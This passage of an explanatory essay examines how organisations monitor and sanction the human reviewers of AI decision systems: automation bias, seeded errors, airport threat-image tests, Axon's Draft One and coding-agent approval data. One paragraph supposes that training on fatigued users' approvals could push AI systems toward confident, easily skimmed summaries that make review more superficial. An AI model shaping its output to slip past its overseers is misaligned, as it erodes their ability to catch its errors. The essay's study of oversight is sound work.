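# Monitoring and Sanctioning the Human Operators of AI Decision Systems

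## Why the people who review automated decisions are monitored

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and police forces use software to recommend decisions about people, and many assign an employee to check each recommendation before it takes effect. The employee often approves it without really checking it. Some organisations have therefore begun to monitor these reviewers. They log the reviewers' decisions, plant mistakes to see who catches them, send warnings, and sometimes discipline people who miss too many.

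This invented example is used throughout. A benefits officer in a city welfare office receives 1,000 recommendations a month from an AI system that reads claims and proposes to grant, cut or refuse a payment. Two per cent of the recommendations, or 20 a month, are wrong. The officer works 160 hours a month, so she has a little under ten minutes for each file, provided she does nothing else. On average, she must read fifty files to find one wrong recommendation, which takes about a full working day. If she approves everything without reading it, 980 of her 1,000 decisions will still be right.

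The software is a decision system, a program, often AI, that recommends or makes a decision about a person or an action. The officer is its operator, the person who uses or reviews its output and can change it. (The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "operator" differently, for companies.) The welfare office is the deployer, which puts the system to use and directs the officer's work. When the officer rejects or changes a recommendation, she overrides it, and her override rate is the share of outputs she overrides. When she approves outputs without examining them, she is rubber-stamping.

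The practical reason for monitoring reviewers is that an approval looks the same in the file whether they rubber-stamped the recommendation or checked it carefully and found it correct. There are also legal reasons. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, Staney (2026) interprets Colorado rules that take effect in January 2027 as putting the burden on employers to show that a person's review of an AI score was real.

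From 2014, Polish job centres used a score built from 24 data points to sort unemployed people into three groups, each with its own kind of help. Clerks could refuse the computer's result, but did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. In Spain, an external audit of VioGén, a system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor. Neither figure proves that people approved results without checking them, since a benefits officer who made no mistakes would still agree 98% of the time with a system that was wrong in 2% of cases. The Polish figure is stronger evidence because the clerks rarely overrode the tool even though many job centres were dissatisfied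 with it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of the centres called the profiling useless in daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

### Automation bias, complacency and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. The benefits officer makes one if the system proposes to stop a payment over undeclared income and she agrees, although the payslips are in the file. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. The officer makes one if the system passes a claim that is missing a disability supplement and, with nothing to prompt her, she passes it too.

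Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow the aid when it is wrong. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the other instruments never did. When the aid failed to announce six events, they missed an average of 2.44, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never did. Over all 100 events, however, the group with the aid averaged more correct responses, 88.67 against 83.68. Automation can therefore improve a deployer's overall accuracy while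 introducing errors that unaided people would almost never make.

The size of this effect varies a great deal, so findings from students may not carry over to people at work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and found automation bias in 9.0% of the public sample and 3.9% of the cadet sample, though the design could detect only commission errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found it recruited online pieceworkers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the advice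 properly.

Some professionals do resist automated advice. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored mid-range scores, explained away scores they disagreed with, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. But the caseworkers talked each case through with colleagues, whereas the benefits officer reviews decisions alone. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. Overrides take extra work in most offices, because they require a written reason rather than the single click needed for approval.

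Complacency is closely related to automation bias. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual three-part definition: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than the task requires, and performance fails as a result. Complacency is more likely when the system is reliable. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that, for doctors, it is also more likely when they are doing several tasks at once or nearing the end of a shift. The officer's system is right 98 times in 100, and each uneventful week gives her more reason to check less. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, that attention is central to both, and that both occur in experts as well as novices. Practice did not cure complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation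 bias. These findings are compatible with the weaker effects that later studies found among experts, but they suggest that a memo to staff is a poor safeguard on its own.

Attention also declines with time on watch. Norman Mackworth's laboratory studies in the late 1940s established that people who watch for occasional brief signals detect fewer of them after about the first half hour, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. He found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research since.

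Researchers still dispute what declines when people detect fewer signals. Signal detection theory, the standard framework, distinguishes sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression that a signal makes and the average impression that a non-signal makes, divided by their standard deviation. The criterion is how strong an impression has to be before the person reports a signal. Detections fall if d′ shrinks or the criterion becomes stricter, but a person who looks away or daydreams produces a similar pattern with no change in either. The difference matters when trying to improve reviewers through rewards or punishments, because an incentive might well change the criterion or restore attention, but it is harder to see how it would restore lost sensitivity.

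Mackworth's signals appeared only briefly, but a wrong recommendation stays on the benefits officer's screen until she deals with it, so the rarity of errors is probably the greater difficulty for her. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They decide faster that no target is present and report fewer targets, whether or not one is there. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases were positive. Although radiologists are experts with good reason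 to be careful, they had missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in routine practice.

### The task that automation leaves to people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before anyone applied it to AI. She wrote about process plants and flight decks, where engineers had automated the routine work and kept a person to watch for trouble. She argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

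Bainbridge then considers what the operator needs to do that remaining work. Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge of the process, which people build and retain by using it and seeing the results. An experienced operator who has only watched for months may therefore have become inexperienced by the time the machine fails, when the work is hardest. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

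Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's half-hour limit on sustained attention and dismissed the usual remedy of making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper difficulty is that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen, so Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

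"Impossible" is too strong in the benefits officer's case. Her files do not change in real time, the rules of entitlement are written down, and she can work out a claim by hand as long as she remembers how. An officer who joined after the system arrived may never have learned, so Bainbridge's point about skill applies in full. The point about speed applies only if the deployer sets a caseload that leaves no time to calculate.

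More than forty years later, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extended the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. These are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, with little direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's steps, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. Repeated requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop looking at what they approve. The agent also does the work that once kept the user's judgement in practice.

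Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that did not exist in the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers often train AI systems on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make later reviews even more superficial.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper combines other people's findings, and some of its claims have better evidence than others. The evidence for approval fatigue is good. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In a test by Anthropic that Hyrax summarises, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands; they blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. But a decline within one session shows fatigue, which a night's sleep may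 undo. For lasting damage to skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and it remains uncertain how much skill reviewers lose by reviewing. They describe the training loop as a potential one. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise.

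Langer and colleagues, reporting on a 2025 seminar of oversight specialists, record the view that the human difficulties are "old human factors wine in a new bottle."

### The monitoring loop

Mitchell and colleagues include monitoring the overseer among their remedies, arguing that an organisation can measure the quality of oversight much as it measures anything else. Such monitoring is a loop of five steps: record, indicator, flag, feedback and consequence.

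For every file, the welfare office logs the system's recommendation, the officer's decision, the time she took and the documents she opened. The office uses this log to calculate indirect indicators of her attention, such as her review time or override rate. It may also plant seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs, among the real ones and count how many she catches. Bainbridge would have advised caution, since she thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially because the operator would stop trusting it.

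A flag signals that an operator's record has crossed a set limit and needs a closer look. Suppose an operator approves 300 recommendations in a row. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and the errors fall independently, the chance that all 300 were correct is 0.98 to the power of 300, or about 1 in 430, so the run warrants a review. A run of 100 approvals would mean little, because all 100 recommendations would be correct about 13% of the time. Even the run of 300 does not prove that the operator missed errors, because the developer may have improved the system that month.

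Feedback means telling the officer what she missed, preferably soon. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes. The software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images of baggage and immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed each one. The consequence is whatever the deployer does next. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed seeded errors should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Some deployers use an escalation ladder, a fixed series of responses to repeated flags, from a reminder through retraining to suspension or dismissal. The following month's record shows whether the officer's work has changed, and the loop starts again.

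Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer can use data meant to support oversight in performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. An officer who knows that her office tracks her review time can leave each file open while she answers her email.

### Four views and two questions of fact

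The dispute is mostly about what should happen after monitoring finds a mistake. Some hold that operators should face consequences, because anyone with the power to stop a wrong decision has a duty to examine it. Others would give operators feedback without punishment, so that they admit their mistakes and learn from them. Those who would hold the organisation responsible point out that it chooses the system, sets the caseload and decides what difficulties operators face if they override a decision. Critics of the monitoring itself argue that it harms the workers, whether or not it improves decisions.

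These views differ on two questions of fact: whether accountability makes operators more careful, and whether penalties make them defer to the machine. Mackworth's exhortations achieved nothing, but listeners can ignore an exhortation without consequence. If reviewers in experiments performed badly because they had no incentive to do well, an incentive may help. On the second question, AlgorithmWatch reports that the Polish clerks mostly lacked time to consider their decisions, and that they also feared repercussions from supervisors if a decision was later questioned. A benefits officer who expects blame for wrongly overriding the machine, but not for wrongly accepting its decision, can protect herself by accepting every decision.

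## How monitoring systems measure an operator's attention and judgement

Before a deployer warns, retrains or advises an operator, it needs a record that distinguishes careful review from rubber-stamping. No log records attention directly, but the welfare office can count the officer's overrides, time her decisions, list the documents she opens and compare her with a colleague. It can also have her decide some files without the AI, or plant errors for her to find. Each of these indicators measures something that usually accompanies careful review, but any one of them is misleading on its own.

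### Override rates

The override rate is the easiest indicator to collect, because it requires only the system's recommendation and the officer's final decision. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 recommendations in a month, of which 20 are wrong. The first overrides exactly those 20. The second reads nothing and overrides 20 at random. Both have an override rate of 2%, but the second officer catches on average only 0.4 of the 20 errors, and in about two months out of three she catches none. Her other overrides replace correct decisions with wrong ones. About 39 of her 1,000 decisions end up wrong, nearly twice the 20 that would be wrong if nobody reviewed the recommendations.

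The override rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the officer. If the developer halves the system's errors, a perfect reviewer's override rate falls from 2% to 1%, and she appears less careful than before. The system may also err more often on self-employed claimants than on pensioners, in which case an officer who handles self-employed claimants will override it more often than a colleague who handles pensioners.

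The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is similarly cautious. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), describes counting rejections as a simple method that can serve as a starting point for further investigation. The regulator announced its finished guidance that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

An override log is more useful when it includes reasons. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, publishes an audit toolkit for organisations that use AI. *Human review*, a part of that toolkit, recommends that organisations log each override with the reason for it and record what reviewers considered in reaching their decisions. A supervisor can check "the March payslip shows no earnings" against the file, but cannot check "disagree". The ICO also wants organisations to be able to re-review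 or overturn past decisions, for instance after discovering one "rogue" reviewer, which is hardly possible without such a log. Many offices, however, require a reason only for overrides, so their logs contain the least information about the officer's approvals, which is where any system errors she missed will be.

### Hits, false alarms and response bias

Signal detection theory replaces the override rate with two numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations the officer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations the officer overrides. A perfect reviewer has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, while a reviewer who overrides 2% of recommendations at random scores 2% on both.

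The hit rate and false-alarm rate together give an estimate of sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The usual formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. Equal rates give a d′ of zero, which is the expected score of someone who overrides at random. The same two rates also give response bias, a person's readiness to object whatever the file contains. A common measure is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A c of zero is neutral, and a higher value means that the person needs stronger evidence before objecting.

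The table adds two more invented officers, one quick to object and one slow to object.

| Officer | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct recommendations overridden (of 980) | Override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides at random | 0.4 | 19.6 | 2.0% | 0 | 2.1 |
| Quick to object | 16 | 49 | 6.5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Slow to object | 12 | 10 | 2.2% | 2.6 | 1.0 |

An office that ranked its staff by hit rate would put the quick objector well ahead, at 80% against 60%. Yet the two officers are about equally good at telling correct decisions from wrong ones, and differ mainly in how much doubt they need before they override a decision. Which of them serves claimants better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If most errors are wrongful refusals, the quick objector gets four more families their money, but she also changes 39 more correct decisions. Any officer can also reach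 a hit rate of 100% by overriding every decision.

The formula for d′ assumes that impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. Hofer and Schwaninger, psychologists who study airport baggage screening, found that screeners' data departed systematically from the expected pattern. For certification and testing, they recommend reporting A′, an alternative measure of sensitivity, alongside d′, and advise against relying on the hit rate alone.

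Both rates are hard to measure in practice because someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. A senior officer can rework a sample of finished files to find out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a senior radiologist audits colleagues' diagnoses. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* suggests a fixed sampling rate, such as 10% of decision logs. For the benefits officer, that means 100 files a month. About 98 of them would have correct recommendations, enough to show over a few months whether she objects too readily. Only about two would have wrong ones, so the audit would take years to establish how many errors she catches.

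### Overrides judged by their results

Researchers can sometimes measure an operator's judgement by checking decisions against later events. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, does this for American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved if released, so the economists used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to compare the judges' decisions with the algorithm's. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to react less to striking but uninformative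 events.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still hire a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who did so more often made worse hires on average, judged mainly by how long the new workers stayed.

Organisations can therefore use override records to identify skill, provided that they link each override to a result. The records also give a reason not to set a minimum override rate, since most of the judges and many of the managers would have done better by overriding less. The method suits a welfare office less well, because claimants sometimes appeal against wrongful refusals but hardly anyone appeals against an overpayment. An officer whose mistakes are mostly generous would therefore look better on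 this evidence than one whose mistakes are mostly harsh.

### Time, evidence and second opinions

Because results arrive late or never, deployers also measure how people work. The simplest measure is the time between opening a file and deciding it. The benefits officer has just under ten minutes per file on average, but the file of a single claimant with no income might take three minutes and that of a self-employed couple twenty-five. An officer who receives mostly simple claims will look hasty beside her colleagues even if she skips nothing. The office should therefore compare the time spent on each decision with the usual time for files of the same kind, allowing for the number of documents and the type of income. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens holds that there is no single ideal review time because it depends on context.

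A very short review time is stronger evidence that an officer did not read a file than a long one is that they did. Nobody can read forty pages of bank statements in twelve seconds, but a file that stays open for twelve minutes may have been on the screen while the officer was away. The pattern across files is probably more informative than the average time, because it can distinguish a careful reader, who takes longer over thick files than thin ones, from someone who approves everything after the same short pause.

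The office can also record which documents the officer opened, to help show whether she checked the facts of the case. If the system proposes to stop a payment because of undeclared income, and the officer agrees without opening the payslips, she cannot have checked the reason unless she already knew the answer, perhaps from an unlogged telephone call with the claimant.

An operator can open a document without understanding it, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with AI coding agents, cites research in which displaying a permission request did not ensure that users understood it. It also cites developers who found an agent's unfamiliar code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues report the same shortcut among experienced developers, who also assumed that an agent would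 do what its plan said. A log would record that these people had consulted evidence, as it would for a benefits officer who read the AI's summary of the payslips but never opened the payslips.

Comparing the decisions of two reviewers checks their judgement without relying on how they click. The EDPS checklist provides for more than one person to independently oversee decisions with legal or other serious effects, and for the organisation to document how often operators agree. When errors are rare, raw agreement is high even between careless operators. Two officers who approve everything agree 100% of the time, and two who each override 2% of files at random still agree on about 96%. If two careful officers each override 20 of 1,000 files, and 15 of these are the same, they agree on 99%, only about three percentage points more than the random pair. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for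 chance, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It is about 0.74 for the careful pair and zero for the random pair.

Even a high kappa shows only that the officers' decisions are consistent. If both officers see the same wrong recommendation first, they may both follow it, so the second reviewer should decide before seeing the system's output or the colleague's decision. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because an officer who differs from the rest of the office may be the only one who has read the file.

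Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the EDPS suggest having operators decide some cases without an automated recommendation. This can show whether their errors come from not knowing the rules or from deferring to the system. Suppose the benefits officer decides 17 of 20 difficult files correctly when she works alone, but only 9 of 20 similar files when the system shows her a wrong recommendation. She knows the rules but is deferring to the recommendation. If she gets only 9 right both times, she needs training in the rules, and advice to be more sceptical of the system will not help much.

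The office has to build such a test from files with known answers, matched for difficulty, because fifty files chosen at random would contain, on average, only one that the system would have got wrong. The officer will notice that the recommendation is missing, so she will know that the whole decision rests on her, and perhaps that someone will mark it. The test therefore measures what she can do, which may differ from what she does late on a Friday with sixty files waiting.

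### Seeded errors

Seeded errors test officers under ordinary working conditions on cases where the correct answer is known. The office alters a recommendation so that it contradicts the evidence, puts the file in the officer's normal queue, and sees whether she objects. All three regulators include some form of this test. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes recurring mystery shopping, in which an organisation introduces misleading data or outputs and checks that reviewers detect them. The ICO expects organisations to log overrides, but lists mystery shopping only as an option to consider. The EDPS says testing should not harm operators' performance or affect individuals, and wants organisations to document the accuracy and speed of the response. A welfare office must therefore intercept every seeded file before a claimant loses a payment.

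The evidence log helps explain why an officer missed a seeded error. If she never opened the payslip that contradicted the recommendation, she missed the error because she did not look at it. If she read the payslip for three minutes and still approved the recommendation, she may have misunderstood the rule, or the seeded error may have been debatable.

The number of seeded errors limits what the office can conclude. Suppose it plants 20 and the officer catches 16, a hit rate of 80%. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, and the office cannot tell whether she is above or below a pass mark of 75%. If she catches 80 out of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%, which still includes the pass mark. At the same hit rate, the office would need about 400 seeded errors for the whole interval, 76% to 84%, to be above the pass mark. At 20 a month, that would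 take 20 months, during which the officer's skill, the rules and the AI system may all have changed.

Planting more errors each month would shorten the wait, but it would also make wrong recommendations more common in the officer's work. Twenty extra errors already double the number she meets, and a hundred would raise the share of recommendations that are wrong from 2% to about 11%. People find a larger share of targets when targets are common, so she would probably perform better under the test than she does without it. That would benefit claimants while it lasted, but her score would be a poor guide to how she would perform if the seeding stopped.

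The office faces a different statistical problem when it tests everyone. Suppose it employs 200 operators, 10 of whom are inattentive, and its test flags 80% of inattentive operators and wrongly flags 5% of careful ones. It will flag 8 of the 10 inattentive operators and 9 or 10 of the 190 careful ones. More than half of the people flagged have done nothing wrong, although the test sounds accurate, because careful operators outnumber inattentive ones by 19 to 1.

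Repeating the test can increase or reduce false flags, depending on how the office uses the results. If the office runs the test every month and keeps a permanent note of every flag, a careful operator has a 46% chance of collecting at least one in a year. If it acts only when an operator fails two tests in a row, it can expect to flag 6 of the inattentive operators and, most of the time, none of the careful ones. The second calculation assumes that the results are independent, so that a careful operator who fails once is no more likely than another to fail again. That assumption would not hold for an operator with an unusually hard caseload, which could make her fail in both months. The office should therefore examine a flagged operator's files before taking any other action.

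### Threat Image Projection

Airports have used seeded errors for longer, and on a far larger scale, than any welfare office. Their Threat Image Projection (TIP) software shows screeners fictional threats in X-ray images. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes two methods. For cabin bags, the software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb at a random position in the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Cabin bag screeners can see the passengers and their luggage, so they could recognise an image of a nonexistent bag as a test. Hold baggage screeners often work out of sight of passengers, so the software can show them a complete, prepared image of a bag with a threat inside.

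A screener who suspects a threat must respond within a set time. The screener gets messages about hits and misses, and also after raising an alarm when the software had inserted nothing. In cabin screening, such an alarm may be correct, because the bag may contain a real prohibited item. The system records these correct alarms together with mistaken ones, so Hofer and Schwaninger could not calculate a valid false-alarm rate for cabin bags. A valid rate can be calculated for hold bags, because the software used there can also show prepared images of harmless bags.

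Hofer and Schwaninger tested whether the scores reflect stable differences between screeners. They split each person's results in two, for example into even and odd days, and correlated the halves across all screeners. If the scores do reflect stable differences, the same people should do well in both halves. For 333 cabin screeners, with about one TIP image for every 50 bags, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and only 0.33 with seven months. Comparing successive periods of one to three months gave a correlation of at most 0.58. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, the correlation was 0.70 with one month of data and 0.94 with sixteen months.

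Much of the gap probably came from the difficulty of the images. The cabin screeners caught nearly everything, so their scores hardly differed and chance determined their rank. The hold-baggage library paired 64 bombs with bags at eight levels of difficulty, which spread the scores out. Response bias varied widely in both groups. Among cabin screeners, the alarm rate outside the test ranged from 0% for one person to 19% for another, so a high hit rate might partly reflect a readiness to stop bags.

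Twenty years later, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied cabin baggage screening with much more data. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* analysed 1.2 million threat image projection (TIP) images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Reliability rose with the number of images, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts: if a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

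On average, a screener had to see 125 images in a half-year for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues regard 0.7 as enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For results that have consequences for a person, including compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The average screener saw 345 images in a half-year, which is usually enough for 0.8 but not for 0.9. In the last half-year of the study, when hit rates had risen and screeners differed less, a reliability of 0.9 required 728 images, and no screener saw that many.

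If the same figures held for benefits files, a monthly test of 20 seeded errors would have a reliability of about 0.27. Roughly a quarter of the variation in officers' scores would reflect real differences between them, and the rest would be luck. The office would need to combine almost eleven months of tests to reach 0.8 and two years to reach 0.9. Benefits files may behave differently from X-ray images, and an office whose staff differed greatly could manage with fewer tests. The calculation still suggests that luck would mostly determine an officer's place in a monthly ranking.

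A reliable score may also measure the wrong thing. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which a third of the TIP images at one airport looked artificial to screeners. A screener could get better at spotting crude images without getting better at finding guns. Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better TIP scores did better on these tests, and an increase of one standard deviation in the TIP hit rate was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing. An earlier study by another team had found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another, but the larger sample used by Buser and colleagues makes the positive result more credible.

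The screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats. Average TIP scores also rose over the four years, but the data could not show whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise images they had seen before. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. A welfare office would have to replace its planted errors for the same reason, particularly if officers tell each other about them.

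### Planted errors in police reports

Draft One, a product of the police-equipment company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report, which the officer should correct and then sign. Stanley (2024), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, writes in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* that departments can have the software insert seeded errors, which are silly sentences placed at random, such as a mention of a flying squirrel entering the scene. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive conceding that most agencies were saying "no, they wouldn't use it."

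Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) still includes the setting that inserts errors into drafts. The errors don't appear in the preview, only after the officer inserts the draft into the report. The officer cannot copy the text or submit the report while any of them remain. Departments can also require or recommend a minimum amount of editing. Before finishing, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail.

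Planting errors in a report is a weaker test than TIP, and perhaps has a different aim. A planted flying squirrel tests whether an officer has read the page, but not whether they would notice that the software had changed "I didn't hit him" to "I did hit him", an error that could send someone to prison. Officers must remove every planted error before they can submit the report, so the requirement makes them look for these errors but does not by itself produce a hit rate. The minimum-edit rule has a similar defect, because an officer can satisfy it by rewording sentences that were already accurate.

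For a long time, supervisors could measure little about how officers reviewed AI-drafted police reports. In a 2025 investigation of Draft One, Axon's AI report-writing tool, the digital-rights group EFF found that the software kept no copy of the original draft, so nobody could later establish which words came from the AI and which from the officer. An Axon product manager said the company wanted to avoid "disclosure headaches" for its customers. EFF found that the logs recorded only requests for drafts, signed acknowledgements and changes to the settings. A police chief could see that an officer had signed, but not what the officer had corrected. EFF also reported a software bug that let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

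Axon has since added a report on the retention of original AI drafts, and its guide explains how to view them. Where a department keeps the originals, a supervisor can compare both the original and the final version with the recording. A supervisor who took the time to do this would see which mistakes the operator caught and which they missed, whether genuine or planted.

### Whether frequent approval means inattention

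Coding agents provide the largest body of data on how people approve automated actions. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that many people click through by reflex. Anthropic contrasts this with the 39% of the agent's plans that users reject. The comparison shows that users do object to some things, but not that they overlook dangerous prompts. Plans may give them more to object to, since a user can dislike a plan as a matter of taste, while most permission requests are for routine, harmless commands.

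Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence. The testers were paid professionals who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Fewer than one tester in seven refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked only 6 that the check had let through. In this group, frequent approval did go with inattention.

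The exact figure may not apply to everyone. The testers were working in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify making the automated check the default. More than a thousand trials were enough to estimate the group's hit rate at between about 12% and 16%, but each tester faced only one planted command, so the results don't show which testers were generally careful. A deployer could run the same kind of test to find out whether its review process works, without drawing a conclusion about any individual.

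Other figures suggest that people who approve more may be supervising differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something goes wrong.

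This is plausible, but the interruption rate has the same weakness as the override rate. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same data that experienced users do not intervene much more often, given how much more freedom they allow the agent. Someone who has switched off the prompts can no longer refuse one, so some objections would now be recorded as interruptions instead of refusals. Not every interruption corrects a mistake, either. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had enough help. Interventions can also become less frequent as the agent's work improves. Among Anthropic's own staff, they fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks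 doubled.

To learn whether experienced users are more attentive, researchers would have to plant errors in the sessions of both new and experienced users and compare how many each group stopped. This would still test only one kind of attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out that researchers have hardly examined whether users who review an agent's code carefully also take care in approving its actions. Similarly, the benefits officer may examine every proposal to stop a payment, because she can picture the family that would go without, but approve proposals to grant one with little scrutiny. A test that planted only wrongful refusals would not reveal her inattention to grants.

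## The case for warnings, suspension and discipline

The argument for sanctions starts with the benefits officer's incentives. Reading a claim properly takes her nearly ten minutes, while approving it unread takes seconds, and the file looks the same either way. If she misses an error, it harms a claimant who is not present and may never learn that a person was supposed to check. Caseload targets add to the pressure to skip the reading, because a colleague who approves claims unread will clear more files and look more productive than she does.

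Rough arithmetic shows how weak her incentive to check is. Suppose that checking a file takes nine minutes longer than approving it unread and always reveals a wrong recommendation, and that the office traces only one missed error in ten back to her. Two files in 100 contain an error, so the probability that she is penalized for skipping a file is 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500. If she cared only about her own time, checking would be worthwhile only if the penalty were as bad for her as losing more than 500 × 9 minutes, or 75 hours. If the office also planted 20 errors a month and noticed every one she missed, the probability would rise to about 0.022, and the penalty needed to make checking worthwhile would fall to the equivalent of just under seven hours.

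The calculation leaves out conscience, which keeps many reviewers careful when nobody is watching. It also assumes that people respond to such incentives, an assumption that experiments on accountability have tested. But it explains why supporters of penalties want mild ones combined with monitoring. Without monitoring, only a severe penalty would outweigh the time saved, and the office would rarely have the evidence to impose one.

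### Institutionalised distrust

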